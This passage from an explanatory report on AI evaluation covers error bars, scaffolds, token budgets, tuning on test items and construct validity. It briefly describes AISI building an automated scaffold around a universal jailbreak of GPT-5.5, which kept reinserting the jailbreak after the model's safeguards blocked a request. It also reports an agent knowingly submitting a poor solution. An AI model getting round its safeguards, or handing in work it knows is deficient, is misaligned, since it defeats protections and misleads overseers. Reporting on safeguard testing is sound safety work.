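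NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to plain averaging, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. If question difficulties don't follow a bell curve, for instance, the intervals may be too narrow.

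Chemistry questions were estimated to be the hardest for these 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were a poor guide, as questions labelled hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates and expert-level all had about the same median difficulty for the models. People and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be wrong even for people.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables of penguins and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Their results varied more between questions on the penguin task and more between repeated answers on the logic task. For a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the penguin task and from extra runs on the logic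 task. NIST used the same breakdown to examine differences between languages on Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test.

### How often reports include error bars

Many benchmark results are still published without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 conference papers, published up to 2024, that introduced benchmarks, and only 16.0% used either to compare results. According to *FlyAOC* (2026), the papers behind several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, report scores without formal confidence intervals.

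More recent papers may do better, at least in some areas. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) covers papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model as the judge. About 46% of those to which the question applied disclosed some uncertainty, and about 20% reported replication. A language model classified the papers and matched human checks about 88% of the time. These papers are of a different kind from the 445, so the higher figure doesn't establish a trend.

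Developers also differ in how they report the uncertainty in their own models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three detailed reports from spring 2025, on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

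An error bar on a finished model's score doesn't include the chance variation from training. If a developer trains the same design twice from different random starting points, the two models will score somewhat differently, so showing that a new training method works better takes more than one training run. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 4 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models mentioned more than one run or gave a spread across runs.

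### When the items are not a random sample

The standard error formula assumes that each item is a separate random draw. Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one project. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so the evaluator learns less from ten such questions than from ten unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points when the grouping was taken into account.

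Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary by chance when problems share templates, using school maths problems made by changing the details in each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to another. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time. A standard correction suggests that those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

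Evaluators can correct for families if they know which items belong together, but it is harder to correct for items that nobody drew at random. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling to choose items, and 7.0% used it alone. Many others used whatever data was easy to get. The programming study used the 100 newest public problems on one website (99 after exclusions), and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that treating these as a random draw is an idealisation. For GPQA-Diamond, the "similar questions" that generalized accuracy refers to would be others that specialists might have written and that would have passed the same filters, and nobody can list or sample from that population.

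A confidence interval doesn't account for bias in the choice of test items. In the refund test where every simulated customer deserves a refund, a score of 74% on 100 customers has an interval of about 8.6 points either way. With 10,000 customers of the same kind, the interval would shrink to about 0.9 points either way, but the manager still wouldn't know whether the agent refuses customers who don't deserve a refund.

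## How scaffolds and budgets change what a test shows

The vendor in the refund example could raise its 74% score without changing the language model. It could rewrite the agent's instructions, add a tool that finds orders by postcode, have the agent check its work before paying, or let it use ten times as many tokens per customer. These changes are legitimate, and the retailer might welcome them, but the new score would be for a different system.

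### The parts of a scaffold

A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffold has to show it everything it needs at every step. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write this loop as three lines. At each step t:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)

The state sₜ is everything on record so far, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. The scaffold uses a procedure C to build the context cₜ, the text the model will see. The model π then produces an action aₜ, with some randomness. The scaffold carries out the action with a procedure U, collects the result oₜ and updates the state. Another procedure checks whether to stop. The model appears only in the middle line, and its only input is cₜ. If the scaffold leaves the returns policy out of cₜ, even an excellent model can't apply it.

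Tools are the actions the scaffold can carry out, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. Context management means choosing what to keep when the history grows too long to fit in the model's context. A common method is *compaction*, in which a model summarises the older steps and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. Memory is what the scaffold stores outside the context, such as notes in a file, for the model to read later. A scaffold also has prompts, and retry rules for when a tool fails. Some scaffolds call other models, or extra copies of the same one, to plan or check the work.

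METR uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon measurements, and in February 2026 it compared them with two commercial products. ReAct is little more than a basic loop in which the model acts and reads the result. To fix a bug, the model might open a file, change a line, run the tests, see one fail and change another line.

METR's Triframe scaffold adds several calls to the model before every action. The model suggests a strategy in one call, proposes possible actions in others, and then compares the proposals in more calls. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Each step uses more tokens, but the system has a chance to discard a bad idea before acting on it.

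Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the older model of the same name), has a loop much like ReAct's, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start *subagents*, which are extra copies of a model that search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its product for its own models.

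### Studies that found large differences

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that the scaffold affects the result more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark, and that weaker models are especially sensitive to it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models with similar published coding scores on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice under each of three scaffolds. The minimal scaffold had no retries and no compression of the history. The improved scaffold added both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state after a mistake.

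| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching from the minimal scaffold to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points. Under any one scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart, and a different model came first under each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks and leading models, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

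The changes in first place are weaker evidence than they look. Each score comes from 200 attempts, so Kimi K2.6's half-point lead under the improved scaffold amounts to one attempt. The design also makes a large scaffold effect likely, because the researchers chose closely matched models and very different scaffolds. They don't claim that the same ratio would hold elsewhere.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other under the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by about twice the gap between first and sixth place.

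Changing the scaffold can change cost even more than accuracy. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analyzed accuracy and cost for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually runs each model under both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Cost and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation in scores, and adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model.

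Changing the scaffold also changed how models ranked. On GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as web research, two models kept the same order under two different scaffolds only about 58% of the time, little better than chance. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

These results depend on the general-purpose scaffold the leaderboard used as its baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many other scaffolds would have looked very good against a baseline that allowed no tools. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effect hard to separate from the benchmark's. The specialist scaffolds may suit their own benchmarks so closely that they would do worse on others.

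### Four predictions tested on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered four predictions before collecting any data. The study ran five models under three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first scaffold was ReAct. The second used a planner to divide up the task, an actor to carry it out and a rater to review it. The third wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then started afresh to carry it out.

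Some of the Claude models' attempts crashed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the testing software could not read. Most of these crashes happened under the two scaffolds with a planner. Starace therefore reports the results both with the crashes counted as wrong answers and with them left out.

The study first predicted that the choice of scaffold would move at least one model's score by 10 points or more on the easier Level 1 questions. It did, as Claude Haiku 4.5's best and worst scaffolds were 23 points apart when crashes counted as wrong. The largest gap was on the harder Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater scaffold. That 28-point gap excludes crashes, and it falls to 14 points when they count as wrong.

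Starace also expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. With crashes excluded, this held on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the strongest of these models, was the most sensitive to its scaffold there, so Starace rejected the prediction.

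Another prediction was that the three-role scaffold would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. Excluding crashes, it beat ReAct on Level 2 by 19 to 28 points for the three Claude models. It led by about 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2 for GPT-5.5, differences that could be chance. On Level 1, only Sonnet clearly gained. Starace concluded that the benefit depends more on which company made the model than on how strong the model is.

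The last prediction, that planning first would help on questions with attached documents, failed. Only one of ten combinations of model and level supported it, and that support disappeared when Starace removed the crashes. The test was also poor because there were only 16 such questions, and on the harder ones Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores.

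ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so part of ReAct's deficit may come from its tools rather than its loop. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan probably helps more without extended reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use.

### Studies that found small differences

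METR found no clear benefit from the commercial products when it compared the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. To see how much of any difference was chance, METR used a *bootstrap*, drawing many random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

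METR also checked whether the products had run out of tokens. It gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens per attempt instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

Judging from the run logs, the products may do no better than a simple loop because METR tested them with no user present. People normally use them interactively and check the work along the way. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do further work, but no user was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks instructions not to give up early might have improved the results moderately.

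In other studies, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than quality. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 under three open-source scaffolds. The choice of scaffold had a fairly modest effect on scores but a large one on running time and cost. *A^2E* (2026) compared nine scaffolds, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of web research, their success rates were similar, but their token use varied nearly tenfold.

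### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers chose what to compare. If the models are nearly equal and one scaffold is deliberately basic, most of the variation in scores will come from the scaffolds. Wang and colleagues instead ran five open-weight models of varying strength under five existing scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 12%. Another 12% came from some scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and the remaining 18% from variation between runs. Neither study gives a general figure, because the shares depend on the range of models and scaffolds tested.

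How much the scaffold matters also depends on the type of task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its fit with the model accounted for 40% of the variation. The histories don't fit into the model's context, so much depends on how the scaffold helps the model search.

Some of the largest effects come from scaffolds that stop an agent from finishing. On two of the four kinds of task, Wang and colleagues could separate whether the agent gave an answer from whether the answer was right. On questions that a model answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed between scaffolds by only 2 to 6 points, while the proportion of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. With one scaffold, Qwen3.6 ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts.

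The researchers then built a scaffold with parts they could switch off one at a time. Without compaction, which summarises the history, the history overflowed Qwen3.6's input limit in 67 of 72 attempts at web-browser tasks, and the model's score fell from 44% to about 5%. They had set the limit low so that compaction would be needed. At the normal limits, the existing scaffolds summarised the history in only 2% to 5% of attempts. In another test, they hid the tools behind a search function. Qwen3.6 found the right tool but then called it in a way the scaffold rejected, and on clinical calculations it used three times as many tokens for the same score.

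The kinds of mistakes a model makes can also depend on the scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Both models tended to fail by reasoning badly under one scaffold, by checking poorly or running out of turns under another, and by idling until time ran out under the third.

Adding components to a scaffold doesn't reliably improve it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, found that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can perform nearly as well as a full framework. This fits METR's result, where both scaffolds that matched the products were general-purpose.

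METR's comparison can't rule out a real difference, because time horizons have wide margins of error. METR also used strong baselines, comparing each product with the METR scaffold that had suited its model better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

It is less clear whether stronger models are less sensitive to their scaffolds. Epoch AI's results suggest that they are, while Starace's results on harder questions suggest the opposite. Overall, the studies indicate that a scaffold that breaks or doesn't fit the model can ruin a score, and that the choice among good ones usually affects cost more than accuracy. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether a scaffold will work well with a model, so it is worth running at least one alternative.

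### How much the agent may spend

Even with a fixed scaffold, a score depends on how long the evaluator lets the agent run. In The Last Ones, a simulated network from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's tests on such networks, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that results were still improving at the highest budget.

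If a model's score is still rising as its token budget grows, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, provided its successes are genuine. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete the attack.

A tight token budget first hides an agent's ability to complete the longest tasks. For 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human takes with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The token count rose roughly in proportion to the human time. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long one needs millions, and a week-long one needs billions.

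Limited token budgets distort measurements of time horizons, which depend on success at long tasks. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the strongest models' time horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend in time horizons over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

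AISI has nevertheless used the 2.5-million limit on purpose, because without it models solve so many of the tasks in one of its test suites that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but the results understate what each one can do.

In other areas, extra tokens may improve results very little. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets on five benchmarks, using one simple ReAct-type scaffold. They compared the results with those at the highest budget that published tests typically allow.

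| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
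| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores didn't rise, even though its usual budget was small. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when the agent gets weak feedback or none. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

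The scoring also favoured long runs. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and on every benchmark except HealthBench, a run counted as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added about 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and about 9 points when they didn't. Scoring only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback lowered the results on most benchmarks. Counting any right answer makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a password works, but not for a refund agent, which can't check a decision by making the payment and then try again if it was wrong.

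A low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, recommends considering cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. If a model succeeds once in 20 tries at that price, each success costs about $200, which many attackers could afford.

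The number of tokens used per success is high at very small budgets because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who can't use a larger budget can reasonably set the limit where this number is lowest, but the model may be able to solve harder tasks with more tokens.

The refund manager has little reason to look for the highest score the agent can reach. If the vendor got its 74% by spending £4 on tokens for each customer but plans to spend 20p once the agent is in service, the score doesn't measure the product she would be buying.

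### Which scaffold suits which claim

*Elicitation* means adjusting the prompts, scaffold and budget so that a test shows what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research suggesting that such techniques can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times the compute.

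How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI separates three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Scaffold and budget it needs |
|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of this kind | The strongest believable setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| Controlled comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance |
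| Safeguard robustness: the protections hold against this kind of attacker | The strongest attack that such an attacker could mount, including a custom scaffold, within a stated budget |

AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows why an attack may need its own scaffold. Its experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity material for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted the pattern automatically and kept using it after the system blocked a request. A test with hand-typed prompts would have supported only the narrower claim that the safeguards resist simple attacks. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look worse than it is.

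The first two kinds of claim call for different scaffolds. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. With a standard scaffold, an evaluator can attribute a difference in scores to the models. But the scaffold may suit one model better than another, as METR found with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and the ranking then applies only to that scaffold.

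OpenAI offers its own Codex as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, which helps other teams use the same version. However, OpenAI has tuned it for its own models, so a rival's model may be at a disadvantage. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models to include at least one run in Codex. That request is easier to defend, because many customers will use those models that way.

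Giving each model its best scaffold creates a different problem, since the result depends on how hard the evaluator worked on each scaffold. Starace notes that, according to METR's main paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. OpenAI says that tailoring a scaffold to every model and task would be ideal but is currently impractical.

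As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues propose running at least two models under at least two substantially different scaffolds. If the same model wins under both, the claim that it is better becomes much stronger. If the order changes, the evaluator should report the change instead of hiding it in an average. Using two scaffolds doubles the cost of an already expensive test, and two is still a small sample, but it is a simple way to catch a ranking that depends on the choice of scaffold.

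The refund manager needs to know what this agent will do with the scaffold and budget that the vendor will supply. Her question doesn't fit any of OpenAI's three kinds of claim, and she doesn't need to know what the model could do at its best or whether it beats another model under equal conditions. For cases like hers, Gundlach and colleagues sensibly advise testing with the scaffold that people will use.

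### Tuning on the test

Elicitation means trying things and keeping what works, which can inflate a score even when nobody intends it. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and every prompt would get 60% of such questions right in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average by chance. That prompt will seem to add 9 points, but on new questions it will fall back to about 60%. In practice, different prompts tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

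Scaffolds can be adjusted in more ways than prompts can. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", or making small changes and keeping those that raise the score on that particular test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest measuring a model's maximum ability by picking the best of several scaffolds, which carries the same risk if the evaluator uses the same test items to choose the scaffold and to report the score.

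The remedy is to tune on some items and report the score on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which evaluators use to read the model's replies closely and try out ideas by hand.
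- A tuning set, usually 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and scaffolds.
- An evaluation set, usually the remaining 20% to 30%, which evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning and then use for the score they report.

The split makes the final score less precise. A score of 60% on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified has a 95% interval of about 4.3 points either way. If the evaluator reserves 100 items for the final score, the interval grows to about 9.6 points. On GPQA-Diamond, 20% of the items is only 40 questions. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items in the tuning set matters more than the proportion, so evaluators with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller share of it.

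Similar items should go into the same set, whether development or evaluation. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 software projects, and a prompt tuned on some of a project's bugs may do unusually well on its other bugs. Splitting the benchmark by project would be a stricter test than splitting it at random, but with so few projects, the score would depend heavily on which ones ended up in the evaluation set.

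An evaluator who splits a public benchmark into a development set and a final set is only partly protected against overfitting, because the scaffold's builders may already have tuned it on every item. She also loses that protection if she changes the prompt after seeing the final score and runs the final set again. Writing new items after the scaffold is finished is safer.

In the refund example, the manager should ask which of the 100 simulated customers the vendor used while improving its agent. If it used all of them, the 74% is probably too high. The roughly 600 customers she needs to support her claim about wrong payments should all be new to the vendor. The vendor could tune its agent on a couple of hundred others.

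## Choosing tasks: does the benchmark measure what it claims?

Suppose the vendor writes new simulated customers after it finishes tuning the agent, and the agent still scores 74%. The manager no longer needs to worry that tuning inflated the score. But if every new customer deserves a refund, as every old one did, the score still measures how readily the agent gives refunds, although the vendor advertises it as a measure of customer service. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits.

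### From a property to a score

A benchmark's author has to define the property being measured, choose tasks that require it and little else, choose a scoring rule that gives more points to systems that have more of it, and limit claims to the kinds of tasks sampled. A mistake at any one of these steps can make the score misleading.

GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that institutes from three governments used in a joint test, shows how the steps fit together. The property being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are word problems, and the scoring rule gives a point when the model's final number matches the answer exactly. The Singaporean team's first score was low because of its scoring program and its limit on replies, so the score was not evidence of weaker reasoning.

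In the refund example, a good definition would include refusing invalid claims and passing doubtful ones to staff, so the tasks would need customers with valid, invalid and doubtful claims. The tasks should not depend on guessing details such as which date format the order system accepts, because a sound agent could then fail for a reason unrelated to refunds. The scorer would have to check which order the agent refunded as well as whether money went out. If every simulated customer bought clothes for under £100, the manager would have no evidence about how the agent would handle a refund for a £400 coat.

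The last step is easy to skip because a benchmark's name is usually broader than its contents. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that many developers use to test their models. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME is good evidence that a model can solve problems like these, but it doesn't show that the model can calculate with large numbers, which is harder for language models.

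### Reasoning and safety

Some properties are hard to define. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and people disagree about what it is. Test authors can make progress by stating what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning, which gives them something to check. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Changing the names doesn't change the reasoning needed, so part of the original score must have come from something else.

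A model may get a common-sense question wrong because it reasoned badly or because it didn't know a fact needed to answer it. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the model on the facts separately and adjusting the score.

Safety is harder still, because it covers several properties, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 requests for dangerous information but reveals private details in 20 of 100 conversations, while model B refuses 85 of the requests and reveals private details in 5 of the conversations. A benchmark of dangerous requests would rank A as safer and a privacy benchmark would rank B as safer, yet either could reasonably be called a safety benchmark. Averaging the two scores would produce a single ranking, but that ranking would depend on someone's decision about how many privacy leaks are as bad as one dangerous answer.

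A test made up only of dangerous requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything, including a question about how much paracetamol is safe to take. The remedy is to add items where refusing is the wrong answer.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues looked for weaknesses at each of these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, narrowed them down with a keyword search and a language model, and had expert reviewers read those that were left. The final 445 papers each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

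| Step | What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the property | Gave a definition | 78.2% |
| | Gave a definition that other researchers would contest | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Choosing tasks | Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| | Reused items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| | Took all items from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
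| Scoring | Required an exact match with the answer, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Supporting the claim | Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| | Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they depend on judgment. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, before agents became the main focus of testing, so the figures may not describe newer benchmarks. A benchmark with a weakness listed in the table can still be useful. For example, a test built from convenient data may still rank models correctly.

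The review ends with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the property precisely, and say what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure that property and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any dataset reused from earlier work.
5. Prepare for contamination, meaning that test items or answers may have been in the training data.
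6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Measuring nothing else is probably the hardest of these to follow. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured, computer-readable format such as JSON, which can itself be difficult for a model. Bean and colleagues advise testing formatting separately and letting the model try again after a formatting mistake, so that its score doesn't depend on this skill.

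### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to turn construct validity into something researchers can calculate. The idea comes from psychology. Suppose researchers give 50 models five maths tests and five reading tests. If models that do well on one maths test usually do well on the other four, but less reliably on the reading tests, a shared mathematical ability would explain the pattern. A *latent factor model* estimates such hidden abilities from the scores, treating each score as the effect of one or more abilities plus measurement error.

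With language models, this method tends to find one dominant ability that explains most of the scores. Kearns argues that this ability is largely a proxy for model size, because models with more parameters do better at almost everything. AI developers have their own method, which reduces benchmark scores to a few numbers and uses them to predict scores on new tasks. It doesn't account for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of the particular benchmarks and produces abilities that are hard to interpret.

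Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two. It assumes that a model's size influences its abilities, which influence its scores, with some error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using the separate tasks that make up BIG-Bench Hard. It fitted the scores more parsimoniously than the latent factor model and did not have that model's dominant factor, which tracked size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the AI researchers' method did.

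This is progress because it lets benchmark authors detect when a supposed test of reasoning mostly measures model size. It doesn't settle whether "reasoning" is the right name for what a group of tests has in common. It also depends on knowing each model's size, which companies rarely publish for their leading models.

Kearns hopes that the flaws of individual benchmarks will average out across many tests of the same ability. This works if the flaws are unrelated, but adding more tests won't remove a flaw they all share, and nearly all automated benchmarks share one.

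### Tasks that a machine can check

An automated benchmark can only use tasks where a program can identify a good answer. This excludes, or at least makes awkward, tasks where two good answers can look quite different or where experts would disagree about which is better. METR's researchers acknowledged this in their paper on time horizons, in a passage that Witkin quotes against them in *Against the METR graph*. They wrote that automatic scoring constrains the format of solutions and tends to reduce "task open-endedness, and the need for sensible value judgments". None of their tasks involved working with or against other agents.

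The same feature makes a task easy to train on. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable signal of success. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks this is why models have improved so much faster at code and mathematics than at writing or consulting. If he is right, automated benchmarks consist largely of the kind of task on which models have improved most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress but warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

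Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put this more strongly, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Part of their evidence is an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology). The researchers gave leading AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, as written down by the papers' authors, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the results.

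The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents also asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the problems that the experts later found. They responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI services unspent.

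Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The result is still good evidence of a gap, since no machine-scored benchmark would have caught most of these failings.

It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require measuring both kinds of task more than once. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one attempt. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but the newest models' work on such tasks had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at open-ended work too,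 but nobody has a unit that would show whether they are improving more slowly than at code.

Automated scoring can also be too generous on tasks that seem to suit it. For example, a maintainer might send back a patch that passes every test. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

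METR's time horizons illustrate all of this well because the method is public and METR has examined its weaknesses in detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by the time a human expert needs for them, because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and because expert time strongly predicts whether a model can do a task.

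METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes an average of the successful times. It then has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

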